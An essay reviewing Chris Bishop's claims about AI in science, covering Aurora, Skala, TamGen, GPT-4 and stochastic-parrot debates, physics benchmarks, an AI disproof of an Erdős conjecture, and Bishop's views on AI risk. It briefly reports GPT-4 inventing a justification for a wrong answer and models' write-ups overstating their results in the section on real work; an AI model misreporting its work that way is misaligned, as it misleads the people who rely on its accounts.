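Bishop said in the interview that deep learning makes weather forecasts about 1,000 times faster, with high accuracy. That claim has held up well for ordinary weather. Microsoft's own model, Aurora, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Strickland reported that it runs at 5,000 times the speed of conventional methods. Its developers reported in *Nature* in May 2025 that it beat the best conventional model on 92% of the quantities they compared in ten-day forecasts on a grid of about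 10 km. It also predicted tropical cyclone tracks up to five days ahead more accurately than seven forecasting centers did.

Bishop told Strickland that Aurora does more than emulate one simulator. Its developers trained it on many kinds of data, then adapted it to tasks with far fewer measurements, such as forecasting air pollution. But Aurora cannot replace a forecasting center by itself, because each forecast starts from a complete description of the current atmosphere. The centers produce that description by combining observations with their conventional models.

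A second kind of error comes from the simulator. The electrolyte search relied on density functional theory, which calculates a molecule's energy from its electron density. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody has a practical exact formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional, so chemists use approximations. An emulator that matched the simulator perfectly would also reproduce the errors these approximations cause. The plasma controllers have a similar problem, because their training data depend on assumptions about how current is distributed inside the plasma.

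Skala, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, is an attempt to improve the simulator itself. It is a neural network that replaces the approximate functional and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. Its developers trained it on calculations for small molecules that are much more accurate but require much more computation. Its average error in predicting the energy needed to break a small molecule into separate atoms is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, roughly the accuracy chemists need to predict experiments. On large molecules, it requires about as much computation as the faster traditional functionals and about a tenth as much as the more accurate ones in common use.

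That is a much smaller gain in speed than an emulator offers, and the accuracy applies only to molecules made of light elements like those in the training data. Still, Skala addresses a weakness that no emulator can fix, and better functionals would also give emulators better data to learn from.

### TamGen and the search for a tuberculosis drug

The drug project that Bishop described in the interview was TamGen, which Microsoft developed with the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute in Beijing. TamGen takes a protein and generates molecules that might bind to it. It is not an emulator, which would predict the properties of a given molecule, so other programs have to evaluate the molecules it generates.

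TamGen is built like a language model, but its text consists of chemical formulas written in SMILES, a notation that represents each molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2024) report in *TamGen* that the model first learned to predict the next symbol in 10 million such lines from a public database. At that stage it could generate plausible molecules, but not for any particular purpose.

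A second network describes the target, the pocket in the protein where a drug would bind. Its inputs are the types and positions of the amino acids around the pocket, and it gives more weight to pairs that are close together. Bishop mentioned that this part respects the symmetries of physics. The distances do so automatically, because they stay the same when the protein is rotated or shifted. Wu and colleagues handled the raw coordinates by training on randomly rotated and shifted copies, so the network in Bishop's example learned some of its symmetry from data.

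A third component, a variational autoencoder, helps improve a known molecule. It converts the molecule and the pocket into a range of nearby numerical descriptions and picks one at random. The language model then uses that description to generate a new molecule. Repeating the process produces many variations on the original.

The target was ClpP, a protein that the tuberculosis bacterium needs to break down other proteins. In the first round, TamGen generated 2,612 different molecules. The researchers scored them with a program that estimates how well a molecule fits the pocket and another network that predicts biological activity, then kept four. They added three molecules that had weakly inhibited ClpP in earlier experiments. Starting from these seven, TamGen generated 8,635 new molecules, and similar screening reduced them to 296.

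Making new molecules is slow, so the team first searched a catalog of 446,000 commercial compounds for close relatives of the 296. They found 159, of which five worked well. They then synthesized three related compounds, all active, and later eight that TamGen had generated, six of them active, for a total of 14 active compounds. The usual measure of potency is the concentration that halves the protein's activity, so lower is better. The best compound did this at 1.9 micromoles per liter, compared with 100 to 200 for the three weak inhibitors from earlier experiments.

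Bishop told Strickland that the best molecule bound more than 100 times as strongly as the one they started from. The published figures measure inhibition rather than binding, and show an improvement of roughly 50 to 100 times over the weak inhibitors. The best compound was also one the team had bought because it resembled a molecule TamGen generated. Bishop's account was therefore somewhat generous. The six successes out of eight are better evidence for the model, because in those tests the laboratory used molecules that TamGen itself had generated.

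None of the 14 is a drug. Wu and colleagues had not tested them extensively in cells or for toxicity, and they report that TamGen can't reliably distinguish proteins that differ only slightly. Bishop acknowledged in both the keynote and the podcast that much work remained before clinical use.

### More hypotheses than experiments

TamGen generated more than 11,000 molecules over the two rounds, and the laboratory made 11 new ones. Faster computing does not speed up the laboratory work. If a project needs three months of computing and nine months in the laboratory, making the computing a thousand times faster shortens the project from twelve months to about nine.

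Many scientists report something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, combined usage data from Google's Gemini with a survey of more than 600 researchers. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, as Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

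These are researchers' own impressions, and the survey may over-represent heavy AI users because it recruited through online panels. A longer list of hypotheses is also not necessarily better. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspected that many were worth considering. He expects faster progress in fields where researchers can test ideas entirely by computer. Even there, he said, they face limited computing power, a shortage of good data and the cost of large simulations.

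## GPT-4 and the physics student: understanding, creativity and hype

Bishop tried OpenAI's GPT-4 while the project was still secret. In Microsoft Research's *A deep dive into deep learning with Ashley Llorens and Chris Bishop* (December 2023), he compared the experience to the five stages of grief. At first he dismissed the model as a "parlor trick". Then it would produce something so apt that it shocked him, and afterward he would wonder whether he had imagined it. After several rounds of this, he concluded that he was seeing the first sparks of real machine intelligence after 35 years in the field. He considered it primitive next to human intelligence and thought machines had quite a way to go to match the brain.

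Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, who had also tested GPT-4 before its release, had already used the word "sparks" in the title of their paper about it. In Microsoft Research's *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* (2023), Bubeck recalled asking the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. He was sure nobody had posted such a drawing online for the model to copy. The result was imperfect, but it had the parts of a unicorn.

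Bubeck also reported failures, which Bishop's story leaves out. GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level problems and then get an addition wrong. Bubeck would give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which comes to 588, and ask which digit to change to get a different total, such as 595. A person would try the digits in turn and find that the 3 has to become a 4. GPT-4 guessed a wrong digit and then produced a justification for it. Bubeck thought the clearest test would be to prove a theorem that no human knew how to prove. GPT-4 couldn't do that, but he thought it plausible that a later system would.

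### A first-class degree

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Bishop remarked that people judge neural networks by a different standard from humans. Windows Report's *We give students university degrees for the same reason we scold AI* quotes his example of a clever physics student who works hard for four years, scores 95% in the final exam and comes top of the year. The student gets a first-class degree, and nobody says that 95% of the answers were parroting and the other 5% were hallucinations, the usual word for a language model's confident inventions. Bishop wondered whether people react badly to these models partly because they feel the models threaten human specialness. He added that this was pure speculation and might be completely wrong.

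Bishop was criticizing the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used it for a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They start from the view that language pairs form with meaning, whereas a language model trains on form alone. People in conversation each have something to convey and a rough idea of what the other knows. Bender and colleagues hold that a model has neither, and that its text looks coherent because readers are so used to interpreting language that they supply the meaning themselves.

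Bishop's example of the student does not answer this. The definition of a stochastic parrot doesn't mention errors, so a model that scored 100% could still be one. Bender and colleagues had also anticipated the appeal to exam results. Earlier language models had set records on tests of language understanding, and other researchers then showed that the models were exploiting accidental clues in the questions. For example, if the right answers in a test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well just by picking answers that contain it.

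Examiners can infer a lot about a student from an exam score only because they know what students are like. Two candidates might both score 95 out of 100, one because she understands the course and the other because he saw 90 of the questions and answers in advance and guessed half of the remaining ten correctly. On a fresh paper, the first would score about 95 again and the second about 50. Few students can prepare like the second candidate, but a language model's training data may contain almost any published test. Google had put a marker code in one collection of tests so that developers could check whether a model had trained on it, and Bubeck found that GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

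Bishop has a better case against the everyday use of the phrase, in which people take a few mistakes as proof that a model only repeats things. People make mistakes too, and much of what a good student writes in an exam comes from textbooks. His speculation about specialness is weaker, because a critic's motives don't show whether the criticism is right. Bender and colleagues gave other reasons for concern, including the prejudices a model picks up from its training text and people's readiness to trust fluent writing that nobody vouches for.

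### What good prediction requires

Bishop had given a stronger argument four months earlier, when he told Llorens that to best predict the next word, a model is forced to "effectively understand the meaning" of the text. As an example, he said the most efficient way to compress a huge collection of photographs would be to learn how objects, lighting, shadows and reflections produce the images.

The argument relies on the link between prediction and compression, in which a model's error equals the number of bits an ideal compression program would need. The average has two parts:

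average code length = entropy of the source + penalty for a wrong model

The entropy is the unpredictability that no model can remove. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits per toss

A model that gives heads a probability *q* needs 0.9 × log₂(1/*q*) + 0.1 × log₂(1/(1 − *q*)) bits per toss on average.

| Model's probability of heads | Average bits per toss | Penalty |
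|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.208 |

The penalty disappears only when the model's probabilities match the coin's exactly. The same is true of text, where the patterns can be far more complicated than a bias toward heads. If a page reads "37 × 48 =" and continues with 1776, a model that considers all 9,000 four-digit numbers equally likely needs about 13 bits to encode the answer, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. No model can memorize every product, so lowering the error eventually requires some method of multiplying. To this extent Bishop is right, and predicting the next word is a much deeper task than it sounds.

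The mathematics does not prove that a model understands, though. It describes the best possible model and does not guarantee that training will find it. Rare skills also have little effect on the average error. A skill that saves 13 bits on one piece of text in a million lowers it by only 0.000013 bits. Perfect prediction also does not identify the mechanism behind the data. Drawing with replacement from a bag of nine white balls and one black gives sequences with the same statistics as the coin's, so the same model predicts both perfectly. Bender and colleagues could accept the whole calculation and reply that the model has learned which forms follow which. Whether that amounts to meaning depends on what "meaning" requires, which the formula does not specify.

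### Who does the creating?

The interviewer raised a different objection, that the agency and creativity belong to the human user. GPT-4 draws on what people have already made, and a person decides what to ask for and what to keep. Bishop replied that learning from others doesn't rule out creativity, since human experts also build on what they have learned, and expertise makes them more creative. The conversation turned to video-editing software, where the user specifies the structure of the result. With an image generator, the user only types a sentence, and the network supplies almost everything in the picture. Still, something new isn't necessarily creative, and people disagree about which new things have any value.

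Bishop also rejected the idea that neural networks need a separate system of symbols and rules to reason. The brain manages symbolic reasoning with neurons, and he thought GPT-4 showed that artificial networks could do it too. He preferred to keep extending the networks instead of building hybrids. The two approaches have since become harder to separate. The leading systems of 2026 are agents, which combine a language model with tools. They write and run ordinary programs when a problem needs exact computation, though the network still has to work out which program to write. Bishop expected something like this in science, where he imagined a language model calling on simulators and emulators.

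### An exam with new questions

In October 2026, physicists published the results of an exam similar to the one in Bishop's example, but with new questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without web search. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The problems covered 11 areas of theoretical physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. This supports another claim Bishop makes in the interview, that one large general model can outperform specialized ones.

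One question was especially good at exposing agents that only repeat what they have read. It concerned a black string, a relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper works through a very similar problem in five dimensions. Two weaker agents used the paper's formulas unchanged, which gives a wrong answer in four dimensions. Astra gave the right answer, which requires adapting the equations and then solving them numerically.

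The agents did almost as well without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. As far as they know, though, nobody had published the answers, and copying a known formula was often not enough. One weakness of the test is that some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own problems, which could have leaked the solutions. Another is that each agent took the exam only once under each set of conditions.

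It also graded only final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded problems part by part. Five models fully solved 49% to 68% of 63 problems that involved deriving published results. On another 43, with altered physical conditions and no outside help, they scored 19% to 74%. The highest score was on the altered problems, which recitation alone would not explain, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. With tools, four of the models completed more of the altered problems, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

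### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced the kind of proof that Bubeck was waiting for. It disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how to arrange *n* points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each interior point is one unit from four others. If the spacing is 1/5, a point well inside the grid is one unit from twelve others, because a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up also has length 1. Carefully chosen finer grids do better, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

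Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the proof and traced where its ideas came from. In their version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Erdős's grid comes from one simple number system, the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. Mathematicians had already used more elaborate systems, called number fields, in related problems. The proof's counting argument and its infinite sequences of fields also have precedents. The new idea was to use larger and larger number fields instead of refining the grid within one. Each field gives a grid in many dimensions, which the proof then projects onto the plane.

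Perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample this way. The model's recorded reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians found parts of the argument needlessly subtle, and one of them, Will Sawin, found a simpler route. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version assumes only two earlier published results.

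It is very hard to describe this proof as haphazard stitching. Its ingredients came from human work, but so do those of most human proofs. The interviewer's objection still partly holds, because the model supplied the answer but Erdős posed the question. The user doesn't always contribute expertise, though. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical training sometimes prompted the agents that solved open problems. None of this affects Bender and colleagues' point about communicative intent, because a proof can be correct whether or not its author meant to communicate anything.

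### Work without an answer key

AI does less well when nobody has stated the problem precisely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that earlier versions of both, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and a model has to gather the context itself. Ordinary benchmarks often use only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Hong and colleagues compare this training to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college entrance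 exam.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested originality more directly. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

Chandra and colleagues offer an explanation from physics. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions, but the impressions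 fit Owen and Bye's result. The interviewer had a point about choosing problems but was less right about solving them.

### Bishop on the risks of AI

The interview has little or nothing on AI safety. Machine Learning Street Talk divides it into 22 segments, none of them about safety or risk. The last is called "Control", but it covers the control of plasmas and model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller simulates possible actions before choosing one. The closest to a safety topic is a one-minute segment on how hard neural networks are to understand. Bishop was cheerful about this when talking to Llorens, pointing out that researchers can observe every unit in a network at every moment, which they can't do with a brain. But a safety check would also require working out what the units do together, which is much harder than observing them.

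Bishop had discussed AI risk publicly before, in remarks to *The Guardian* in April 2016, when he ran Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory (Gorey, 2016, in *AI expert*). He said he completely disagreed with Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. He feared that too much talk of Terminators and the end of humanity could lead people to reject the technology's benefits along with its dangers. He thought a sentient AI that escaped human control was at least decades away, but he said such a powerful technology was bound to carry some risks.

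Gorey adds that Bishop had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, along with Musk and Hawking, and describes it as a call for greater regulation. But the letter mainly called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Bishop could support such research and still think the warnings were exaggerated.

He went further at a Microsoft event in London in 2019. According to Microsoft's *Don't lose sight of the benefits of AI*, he said that excessive fear was itself a risk, because failing to collect and use data "will literally cost lives". His example was John Snow, the doctor who mapped cholera cases in London in the 1850s and traced them to a water pump. Delay does cause harm, and people who argue for caution should take that into account. But a map of cholera cases cannot act by itself, so the example shows the value of data but is little evidence about the dangers of autonomous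 systems.

Bishop seems to have said little in public about the dangers of AI since 2023. His conversation with Llorens dealt with capabilities and benefits, as did the one he recorded with Strickland a year later. Microsoft, his employer, has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells products that use its models, so it benefits when people are impressed by AI and loses when they are afraid of it. That doesn't make Bishop wrong, but he is not a neutral judge of either hype or fear.

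An AI system could do great harm without being sentient if it competently pursued the wrong goal, and the danger grows if AI can design its own successors. Owen and Bye note that many people, including the leading AI companies, say such self-improving systems could be extremely dangerous. Bishop's 2016 remarks were about Terminators and sentient machines, so they don't address this concern. Bubeck, who also worked for Microsoft, told Llorens in March 2023 that within days his excitement about GPT-4 had given way to some worry about how fast AI was accelerating and where it was going.
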